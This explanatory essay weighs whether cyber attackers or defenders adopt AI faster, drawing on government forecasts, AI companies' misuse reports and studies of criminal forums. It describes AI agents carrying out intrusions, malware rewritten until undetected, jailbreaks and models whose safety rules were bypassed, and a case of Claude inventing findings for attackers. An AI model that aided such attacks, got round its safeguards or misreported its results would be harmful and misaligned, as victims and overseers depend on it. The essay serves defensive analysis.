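# Will cyber attackers or defenders adopt AI faster?

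## The arguments for each side and the judgements of governments

Cyber attackers break into computer systems, or trick the people who use them, to steal money or data, to spy or to cause disruption. Some are criminals, some work for states and some act for a political cause; security staff call them all threat actors. Defenders try to keep them out or limit the damage. They include a bank's security team, the companies that write the bank's software and the government agencies that warn both. AI models that read and write computer code can do part of the work on either side. Attackers and defenders can often use the same model, but they face different obstacles to adopting it.

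### Adoption and the offence–defence balance

Adoption means regular use of AI in real attacks or defence, so trials and unused licences do not count. It is separate from capability, which is what a model can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

The question of who adopts AI faster combines four questions: who uses it first, how widely its use spreads (from a single spying unit to thousands of fraudsters, for example), how much the AI does alone, and what difference it makes to what its users achieve. A model that drafts a message for a person to send has little autonomy, while an AI agent uses tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction between them. The answers to the four questions can differ. A bank could be the first to use AI, and use it on every computer it owns, but still gain less than a gang that uses it once a week for the one step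 that used to delay its attacks.

The offence–defence balance is how much attackers gain from a given effort compared with defenders. Scholars of war first used the idea to judge how strongly states are tempted to attack one another. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that people measure the balance in money spent, damage done, political leverage and even the inconvenience of remembering passwords. He doubted that a single definition was feasible or even desirable, and asked instead which way AI would push the balance from wherever it now stands.

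### The case for defenders

Google argued in a 2024 policy paper that AI can reverse the "defender's dilemma", in which defenders have to stop every attack while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Security teams miss things largely because they have more code, records and alarms than people can read. Lohn noted that they usually cut the data down to a manageable size and throw away useful parts of it. AI could help defenders because it can read far more of the data.

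Lohn collected nine arguments from earlier literature for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders. The dilemma is on the attackers' list, but the defenders' list includes something close to its opposite, which is that an attacker has to get through every layer of defence and a mistake at any layer can reveal the attack. Both can be true, because one vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use, may be enough to get in, but reaching the payroll database from there without setting off an alarm takes several more steps. There are exceptions, such as the Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers read other people's data straight from websites' servers with few further barriers.

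Several of the defenders' advantages come from controlling their own networks. They can record almost anything that happens there without having to hide, and they can buy as much computing power as they can afford and place it next to the data. Lohn gives the example of a gigabyte of software, which a defender can easily scan for flaws. An intruder can neither scan it on the victim's machine nor send it elsewhere without risking detection. Defenders lose this advantage when attackers can do the work on their own computers, such as searching open-source code. Defenders also may not know their networks better than attackers do. Rob Joyce, when he led the offensive hacking team at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that its staff took the time to know a target's network better than the people who designed it.

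Because defenders control the systems, they can also limit how quickly an intruder acts. They can make a large file transfer wait for a person's approval, or lock an account after too many wrong passwords. If an intruder's AI works in seconds, a forced delay of an hour removes much of that advantage, though it makes the systems less convenient to use.

Defenders also have large budgets. Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cited a projection of $213 billion in spending on cyber defence for 2025. Part of this money pays for work that protects many customers at once. When one company's antivirus team recognises a new attack, an automatic update can enable every other customer's software to recognise it too. Google's researchers used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its developers fixed the bug before the faulty version reached users.

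There is also a more theoretical reason for optimism. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whose 2019 analysis Murphy and Stone summarised, argued that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. At low levels of investment, any flaw the attacker finds is probably one that the defender has missed. But a fixed piece of software contains a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find nearly all of them, and from then on extra effort on both sides favours the defender. Cheap AI searches could push software towards that point, although new features and even repairs keep introducing new flaws.

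In the summary of his report for CSET, Lohn wrote that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers if AI can reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm them, if they can keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and attack methods, and if they use their power to impose delays and friction. He called this advantage "far from guaranteed". AI components are often vulnerable themselves, for instance, and an attacker who tricks a defensive agent could turn it against the network it guards. Organisations that remove manual controls may also find it harder to keep operating during an attack.

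### The case for attackers

The case for attackers begins with reliability and speed of change. A company that wants an AI agent to change its firewall settings has to buy the product, satisfy its auditors and get each kind of change approved. A criminal doesn't have to do any of this, and can try another company if the tool fails against the first. Lohn lists defence's need for reliability and its greater bureaucracy among attackers' advantages.

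Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), developed the case in September 2026, in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). He started from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported the steps that follow from it:

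1. A technical problem has a clear measure of success. An exploit, meaning code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability, works or it does not. Automated tools do well with a signal like that, since they can try, read the result and try again.
2. Defensive work often has no such signal, so an automated tool cannot tell whether its action worked. A quiet week after a new firewall rule may mean that the rule stopped the attackers, or that none came.
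3. Defenders act on the live systems that they are trying to protect. An attack that fails may cost the attacker nothing more, but a faulty patch (a software change meant to remove a vulnerability) can cut off remote staff, and a bad firewall rule can halt part of the business. To some board members, Chismon wrote, that would look much the same as an attack.
4. Because the possible harm is large and success is hard to measure, a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

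Defenders therefore "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggled to keep pace. He advised defenders to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and to judge anything riskier by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. His agency is building an automated national defence system, Cyber Shield, though he wrote that nobody should rely on agents for this kind of defence yet.

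Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to running systems, such as installing patches, blocking traffic or shutting down a suspicious program. It is much weaker for searching code for flaws. Defenders get a clear signal there too, because a test input either crashes the program or does not, and they can search on a copy, where a mistake hurts nobody. Attackers also have some tasks with no clear signal. For example, a spy who must stay hidden for months cannot easily tell whether the victim has noticed and is quietly watching.

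Attackers also face obstacles. AI companies can close their accounts, and heavy use of a strong model costs money. Models can confidently produce false results, such as a report of a break-in that never happened, which waste attackers' time as well as defenders'. Lohn observed that more attempts give defenders more chances to discover an attack, trace it to its source and disrupt the attacker's equipment. Many criminals can already rent cheap services that work well enough without AI.

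In May 2025 the NCSC similarly judged, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Open-source models weaken one of the obstacles, because an attacker who runs a model on private hardware has no account that a provider could close, but the other obstacles remain. Attackers can adopt AI quickly because they don't need approval, but a gang whose present methods still make money may see no reason to.

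### A worked example

Suppose attackers and defenders adopt AI at the same time and for the same kind of work. A defender and an attacker start examining the same software on the same day. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, approve and install a patch, while the attacker has to build an exploit. The system is exposed from the day the exploit works until the day the patch is installed.

| Invented case | Find flaw | Write patch | Approve and install | Defender's total | Attacker's total | Days exposed |
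|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| AI on both sides | 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| AI on both sides, fast installation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Equal adoption of AI can help one side much more than the other. In the second row, the defender has adopted AI for technical work as fully as the attacker has, but exposure grows from 5 days to 20. AI cuts the time the defender needs to find and repair the flaw from 10 days to 2. It does not shorten approval and installation, which took 20 of the original 30 days, whereas nearly all of the attacker's time went on work that AI could shorten. In the third row, the models are no better, but the organisation now installs a patch within a day, and exposure falls to 1 day.

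The result is starker if the attacker waits for the patch and studies it to find the flaw. The system is then exposed for the time it takes to install the patch minus the time it takes to build the exploit. Before AI, there is no exposure, because installation takes 20 days and building the exploit takes 25. With AI on both sides, the system is exposed for 18 days, and the defender's faster search for flaws makes no difference. Installing the patch within a day removes the exposure. The NCSC described a similar race in 2025. It said that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its use in attacks had already shrunk to days, and that AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further.

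An exposed system is breached only if someone chooses to attack it and its other layers of defence fail. The example also follows a single flaw. If AI finds many more, patches will queue for approval, and the 20 days could grow.

### Leading and trailing organisations

Approval and installation take longer in some organisations than in others, which is one reason not to treat "defenders" as a single group. Benjamin Murphy of Harvard Law School and the independent researcher Twm Stone divide them into two. Leading-edge organisations, among them the largest technology companies, take cyber risk seriously and have the staff and money to change their defences quickly. Trailing-edge organisations depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. According to UK government figures from 2025 that Murphy and Stone cite, 32% of businesses had a policy of applying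 security updates within two weeks of release, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given any staff cyber security training in the previous year.

Neglect of this kind has often been a sensible bet. Attacks require skilled people, who are scarce and can often earn a good living legally, and the threat of prison deters some of them. Attackers therefore choose targets where the expected return exceeds the cost, so a firm with little worth stealing could hope to be left alone. Murphy and Stone argue that AI makes this a bad bet for two reasons. It makes each further attack cheaper, so more firms become worth attacking. It also brings exploits sooner, so a firm that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow. Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result does not help such firms, because it holds only for defenders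 who invest, and these firms tend to raise their spending after an attack.

Lohn was more optimistic about the same organisations. If AI with expert skill became widely available, a small firm could configure its systems as well as a large one does, and might even become the harder target because it has fewer systems to attack. Lohn described what small organisations could do with such a tool, whereas Murphy and Stone doubt that most of them would adopt it in time. The UK figures on security updates and two-factor authentication support that doubt, because both have been available for years. Murphy and Stone also predict that attackers will turn to these firms once attacks become cheap, but they base this on incentives and offered no count of such attacks. Trailing-edge firms also get some protection, without any effort, from the phones they buy and the cloud services they rent, although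 it does not cover software that they wrote themselves.

Public bodies can also fall behind. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cited a National Audit Office finding that high costs, skills gaps, cultural barriers and scattered responsibilities hold back the replacement of old systems. Experts told POST that AI cannot modernise these systems by itself and that errors could have severe consequences.

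In 2025 the NCSC made a forecast about the same concern. It saw a "remote chance" (about 5% or less on the UK government's scale) of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore judged that there would "almost certainly" (about 95% or more) be a digital divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and "a large proportion that are more vulnerable". The forecast doesn't cover the average defender, and it is compatible with a gain for the best-protected systems.

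### Government judgements

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (2026), an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint call to business leaders. The two American signatories were the head of cyber security at the NSA and the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks. The NSA published the same text as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), so it is a US position as well as an allied one.

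Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, went further in November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his forecast for the near future, and RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports one for 2028. The table separates what the agencies say is already happening from what they expect.

| Source | Judgement | About | Kind |
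|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025 | Threat actors "almost certainly" already use AI to study victims, look for flaws, deceive people, write basic malware and process stolen data | Attackers | Observation |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" by 2027, and skilled attackers will have to stay involved | Attackers | Forecast |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | Adversaries already use AI to move faster and more effectively | Attackers | Observation |
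| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | AI will help to improve cyber defence "over time" | Defenders | Forecast |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | The newest models will transform both attack and defence within months | Both | Forecast |
| Horne in Martin, November 2026 | Major technology providers fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update | Defenders | Observation |
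| Horne in Martin, November 2026 | There is a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months | Attackers | Forecast |
| NCSC in RUSI | By 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Attackers | Forecast |

The Five Eyes agencies wrote about attackers in the present tense, but they wrote about defenders mostly in the future tense or the imperative ("Defenders must do the same"). They described what organisations can gain by building AI into their security work, but didn't say how many have done so. They reported that some attackers use AI, but gave no figures for how many do, how much they leave to the AI or what they gain. The agencies may well have better evidence that is classified, but they were also trying to persuade company boards to act, which is a reason to read their general phrases with some care.

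The forecasts of rising attacks had not yet come true by the autumn. Martin wrote in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the June statement, while no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. In early November experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. This is some evidence that vendors used AI on flaws sooner than attackers did, but it is weak because victims can take months to discover a break-in and many never report one. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote on 1 December of a further jump in what models can do. That jump gives attackers more capability to adopt, but it doesn't show how many have adopted it.

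## What AI companies have caught attackers doing with their models

The companies that run AI models have the most direct evidence of how attackers use them, because they can read what an attacker asked for and what the model did. Victims rarely see those records, so a hospital that finds malicious software (malware) on its network usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish reports about the attackers they catch.

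### How the companies make their reports

Automated filters or investigators flag a suspicious account, the investigators study its activity, and the AI company bans the user. The company may share what it learned with the authorities and other companies, and it later publishes some of the cases. In September, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had picked the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity on Gemini, Google's AI model, as well as its researchers' own work and that of Mandiant, a Google unit that investigates break-ins at other organisations.

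A case of this kind is good evidence that somebody used AI for a particular task, but we can't infer much from it about how many others do. If a company publishes ten cases one year and twenty the next, attackers may have doubled their use of AI, or the company may have hired more investigators. The company also sees an attack through the attacker's use of its model, so it may know that the model copied a database without knowing how much the theft harmed the victim.

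AI companies cannot see what happens on models that attackers run on their own computers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's "cyber special operations", which include harassing dissidents, emphasise locally installed Chinese models, whose use would not appear in ChatGPT's records. But some use that looks hidden does pass through the big companies. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a criminal service sold as an independent model, actually relied on commercial models whose safety rules its makers had bypassed.

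The companies also have products to sell. Google's November 2026 statement on autonomous attacks promoted its product Google AI Threat Defense. This is a reason to give more weight to the details of a case than to the company's description of it, though it doesn't make the cases false.

### Google's reports from 2025 to 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group has reported on attackers' use of AI for long enough to show a trend. In January 2025, it found that AI was mostly making attackers more productive. According to Google's *AI risk and resilience*, they were using it to write deceptive emails in several languages and to help with code. State-backed groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran experimented with Gemini, but they mostly failed to get around its safety rules or do anything new.

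In November 2025 Google described the first malware it had seen that uses an AI model while running. Ordinary malware contains its instructions, which gives security software something fixed to recognise. The new families, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, could use a model to write new code during an attack or disguise their existing code. Google called this "still nascent". Three months later it wrote that attackers were only beginning to show interest in building AI agents.

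The May 2026 report was more alarming. Google wrote that attackers were moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI, and that it had for the first time found a zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. (A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix when attackers start to use it.) The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says Google's discovery of it may have prevented this. At least one attacker had probably used AI for more than emails and routine code, but the case provides little evidence about damage, since the large attack may never have happened.

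By September, attackers were using AI agents to carry out whole portions of an operation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud computing resource and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. But eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) reported that Google had still not observed an attack that was fully autonomous from beginning to end. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that "we can assume" all threat actors now use AI in some capacity. That assumption may be sensible for security planning, but it isn't based on a count of attackers who use AI, and some researchers who study criminals believe that most have not adopted it.

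Two months later, the November issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Its main evidence was a system that Google's researchers found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how several agents compared widely used software before and after each patch, worked out which flaw the patch had removed, wrote an exploit and ran it against systems that had not yet installed the patch. The server also held stolen data, which suggested that the victims included French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack in which AI did everything from finding a flaw to breaking in.

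Google placed the threat at "Stage 5" of its scale, where AI models carry out multiple stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, *Google*). Google also said that exploit_agent worked "without a human in the loop", which is consistent with that definition if the phrase means that nobody had to approve or direct the individual steps. Someone still built the system, and a file on the server had instructions for its user on where to enter the keys for AI accounts. Google cited other cases to support its rating. It had seen attackers use the publicly available frameworks CAIRN and PentAGI against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia, and a group linked to China was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage.

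The stolen data makes exploit_agent much stronger evidence of adoption than a laboratory test would be. Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached, so its scale is unknown. The tools also left traces that defenders could find. Hultquist said that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. As in the worked example above, an organisation that installs patches within hours would have been at little risk from this part of the system.

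AI also produces many exploits that do not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, patched two vulnerabilities on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Otto reports that they were probably AI-generated. More worryingly, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had used in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This is only one month of data, and the count does not separate exploits made with AI from the rest, but it weakens the impression from early November that attacks had hardly increased.

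### OpenAI's finding about old methods

In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google's reports up to then suggested the same. Google's findings had changed a good deal by the end of 2026, so it would be useful to know whether OpenAI's had too.

OpenAI's June 2026 report has no hacking cases, so it can't show whether hackers have gained new abilities since the October finding. Its two cases are covert propaganda campaigns that probably originated in China. In one, the operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. In the other, they criticised American tariffs and technology policy. They used ChatGPT to write short comments, make cartoons, edit work reports and write code to automate social media logins. Most of the posts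 that OpenAI found drew little or no visible response. This is a familiar kind of propaganda done with less labour, which agrees with the October finding. That finding still stands as a judgement about 2025, but Google's later evidence is a reason not to extend it to late 2026.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Most of these reports describe cases one at a time, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts together. Anthropic, where all three authors work, banned the accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The table shows how many accounts used Claude for some of these techniques.

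| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mainly malware | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Disguising files or information | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 55% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Attackers used Claude far more to prepare than to act inside a network. 80% of them used Claude Code, an agent that can run commands as well as write them, so their choice of product doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that attackers can easily test malware in private, whereas a mistake on a victim's live network can give them away. Another is that the figure of 54 includes only movement through a network with Claude's help. An attacker who used Claude to write malware might have moved through the network by hand or with another company's model.

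Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts whose activity they did not know in enough detail to classify, which probably skews the sample towards people who used Claude heavily. The 69% is therefore a share of well-documented, banned Claude users, not of cyber criminals in general.

In the study, Anthropic scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together measures of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

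Anthropic adds the parts of the score rather than multiplying them, so a user can score highly without harming anyone. Someone who builds working malware but never releases it still gets points for intent and for Claude's help. Anthropic chose this method to notice such people early, and it says the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore reflects Anthropic's greater concern about the accounts and cannot be converted into a number of successful attacks.

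Guru and colleagues admit that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Suppose, for example, that 150 riskier and 150 less risky attackers use a model in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 40 of the riskier attackers and 80 of the others, so the riskier ones make up 33% of its bans. It then improves its filters for serious attacks, and in the second half it catches 100 of the riskier attackers and 80 of the others. The riskier attackers' share of bans rises to 56%, even though the mix of attackers has not changed.

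There is some evidence that attackers' use of Claude changed. Between the two halves, its use to find accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and its use to extract data automatically rose by 6.2%, while its use for tool development fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%. Attackers usually do the first two after they have broken in, so this suggests that some had begun using Claude during attacks as well as before them. The changes are small, though, and better filters for serious attacks could explain part of the pattern. The paper also says that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a change in shares among selected accounts cannot establish that.

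### The dispute over GTG-1002

The account with the highest possible score, 100, belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic disclosed the group's espionage campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state. It said the attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. It also said Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

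Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers raised two main objections. The first was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and malware files involved. Companies that report an attack normally publish these so that others can search their own networks for them. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, criticised the omission and said that the attackers had invented nothing new, since they relied on existing open-source tools. The second was that Anthropic had overstated Claude's autonomy. Dan Tentler, founder of the security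 firm Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

Anthropic quickly corrected one figure. It had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands in total, often several per second. As for the evidence, Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. That may have helped those who received the details, but it did not let anyone else check the claims. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues answered Beaumont's point about novelty. They agreed that the techniques were ordinary. GTG-1002 used 30 of them, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It also connected Claude Code to open-source security testing tools. They argued that the operation was new because Claude ran the tools itself, chained the steps together and decided what to do next. They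 also wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but again gave no number.

The figure of 80 to 90% can overstate Claude's role. If Claude sends 900 commands and a person sends 100, Claude has done 90% of the work by that count, even if the person chose the victims, built the system and decided which data to steal. So Anthropic and its critics could agree on what happened in the campaign and still disagree about how autonomous it was. A better measure would be how many skilled people the group would have needed to do the same work without Claude, but Anthropic did not report an estimate. The small number of successes doesn't settle how autonomous the campaign was either, because human spies also fail against many targets.

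### How far the September 2026 cases answer the critics

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. One case is a Russian espionage operation against government, military and diplomatic targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations. The attackers copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

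The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until it went undetected. The people involved mainly adjusted the instructions that drove these workflows. Defenders used to slow an attacker by learning to recognise a tool, because the attacker then had to build another. Anthropic argued that AI shifts this burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory".

Another case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can give access to an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen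 token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

These cases largely answer the objection about evidence. For the Russian operation, Anthropic named the malware, included indicators of compromise and pointed to a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of theft, so outsiders can check at least part of the account. Anthropic also gave the types of victim and the amounts of data stolen in these cases, whereas for GTG-1002 it reported "a small number" of successes. The evidence about GTG-1002 itself is still missing, but the new cases make Anthropic's general claim, that attackers now let agents carry out large parts of real operations, considerably more believable. Google has separately seen PentAGI used in attacks, which also supports the claim, because Anthropic says this framework gives anybody much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

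The answer to the objection about autonomy is weaker. The claim of "nearly all of the work" is Anthropic's interpretation of records that nobody else can see, and it has the same problem as the 80 to 90% figure. In the Russian case, Claude ran commands on victims' systems "under the actor's direction". Anthropic says it tries to judge uplift (how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it) by speed, scale and depth. But ShinyHunters had already carried out several large data thefts, and Anthropic did not compare the new ones with those. Its statement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is plausible, but it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

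The ShinyHunters case also shows that closing accounts, the companies' main remedy, is less of an obstacle to attackers who can steal access to another account. The attackers stole keys to AI services from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their activity would have appeared under a legitimate customer's name.

All the hacking cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and said the safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Attackers could have used them undetected, but if Anthropic is right, the Russian group and the ShinyHunters affiliates did their hacking with weaker models than those some defenders had received early.

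## How common AI is in crime: forums, incident records and fraud

The AI companies' cases can't show what share of attackers use AI. To estimate how common it is in crime, researchers have read what criminals write to one another, counted break-ins and collected victims' reports of fraud.

### What criminals tell one another

Criminals use online forums to sell stolen data, trade tools and ask for advice. A year after ChatGPT's release, the security company Sophos searched four of these forums for discussion of AI. According to its report, *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, two of them had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Many members were selling stolen ChatGPT accounts or sharing jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model ignore its safety rules. WormGPT, a much-publicised chatbot for criminals, had closed in August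 2023, when a developer admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Sophos' follow-up a year later, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, found fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year on one large Russian-language forum, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency. A few criminals had started using AI for spam and for sifting through data, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone was using it to develop new exploits or malware.

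A newer count comes from Dread, one of the largest English-language forums on the dark web. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) started from Dread's main fraud community, followed its references to other communities, and selected nine, on topics ranging from hacking to money laundering. They searched 373,024 posts and comments, written between February 2018 and January 2026, for 32 expressions such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". Only 1,102 of the posts and comments (0.30%) contained a match.

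That percentage understates recent interest, since it includes almost five years before ChatGPT's release. Matches averaged 1.4 per month before the release and 29.1 per month afterwards. Even in the hacking community, which had 62% of all the matches, AI came up in only about 1% of posts and comments. The communities about banks and money laundering had eight matches between them. Sundriyal and colleagues therefore overstate their findings when they write that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge.

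A word search also counts mentions of AI, not its use. It can miss a fraudster who translates messages with ChatGPT, since he has no reason to mention it, and it can count someone who posts a news story about deepfakes but may never have made a deepfake.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the best source on members' opinions, because it relied on reading threads as well as counting them. The study used a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. It selected 97,895 threads, started between November 2022 and December 2025, that contained words connected with AI. This total is a poor measure of how much members discussed AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

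Two researchers then read 3,203 of the threads. They chose some at random, some by topic and most with an AI model they had asked to find discussions of AI-assisted coding. The model's selection would have been misleading by itself because it was overwhelmingly about coding, while the random and topic-based samples showed that other uses of AI were far more common.

Forum members who could already program said that AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary software and often in their legal jobs. Beginners got less from it because they could not spot or fix its mistakes, and ready-made attack scripts served them better. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with AI built in. Jailbreaks became harder to find after late 2024 and often stopped working within days, so the AI companies' safety rules did make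 misuse harder.

Forum members had adopted AI most in schemes that make small sums many times over. They used it to fill websites with text to attract advertising, write e-books and keep up fake romantic conversations. They still had to edit the results, and profits often fell as others used AI in the same ways. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

The researchers later added threads up to July 2026 and found that members had begun using Claude for coding on a large scale from January, as legitimate software firms did. AI was becoming a normal part of their work, but it did not help them much or bring in extra profit. People would announce that they had finished a project with AI, then complain that they could not make money from it. AI agents mostly did dull administrative jobs.

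### Silence and boasting

Forum posts don't cover the attackers with the most to hide. State spying units don't ask strangers for advice, and established gangs can talk in private. Sophos notes that some threat actors may be exploring AI without joining the discussions. Hughes and colleagues accept this limit, but they argue that if AI made a large difference, somebody would be selling the method on the forums by now. This is a good argument about tools that many criminals could use, but it is weaker for a method that is more profitable when few people know about it.

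Forum members also exaggerate. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, which covers posts up to April 2026, describes a seller who promoted an updated version of an established attack tool by advertising its new connection to Claude. Sophos saw this as part of a wider habit of using AI as a selling point, but had not checked whether the advertised tools worked. It also found that only a limited number of threat actors had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people, although job offers for AI specialists had increased since January.

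CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that posts about AI tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026 across Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five markets. The count comes from Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The count may not reflect how many criminals use the tools, because one seller can post the same advertisement hundreds of times and buyers are not included. *Dark AI* (2026), by the security company BI.ZONE, also reports an increase, with discussions of AI-powered attacks on at least seven forums, where the company had seen only isolated posts before 2025.

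### Hutchins's argument that most attackers have not adopted AI

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argued in the September 2026 MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie* that most attackers had not adopted generative AI and had little reason to.

First, attackers automated their work long ago with faster tools. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow by comparison, and Hutchins reckoned that WannaCry could infect hundreds of systems while ChatGPT answered a greeting. Second, criminals can rent malware, spam services and access to company networks, usually for less than it would cost to build and maintain the same thing with AI. Third, existing methods succeed often enough that gangs still do much of the work after breaking into a company by hand, even though a simple script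 could do most of it.

Hutchins supported the point about price with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, with nobody defending it. He estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and thought a gang could hire several people for that. The cost matters less to attackers who steal access to AI services and leave the victim to pay, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did. Prices and success rates also change with each new model.

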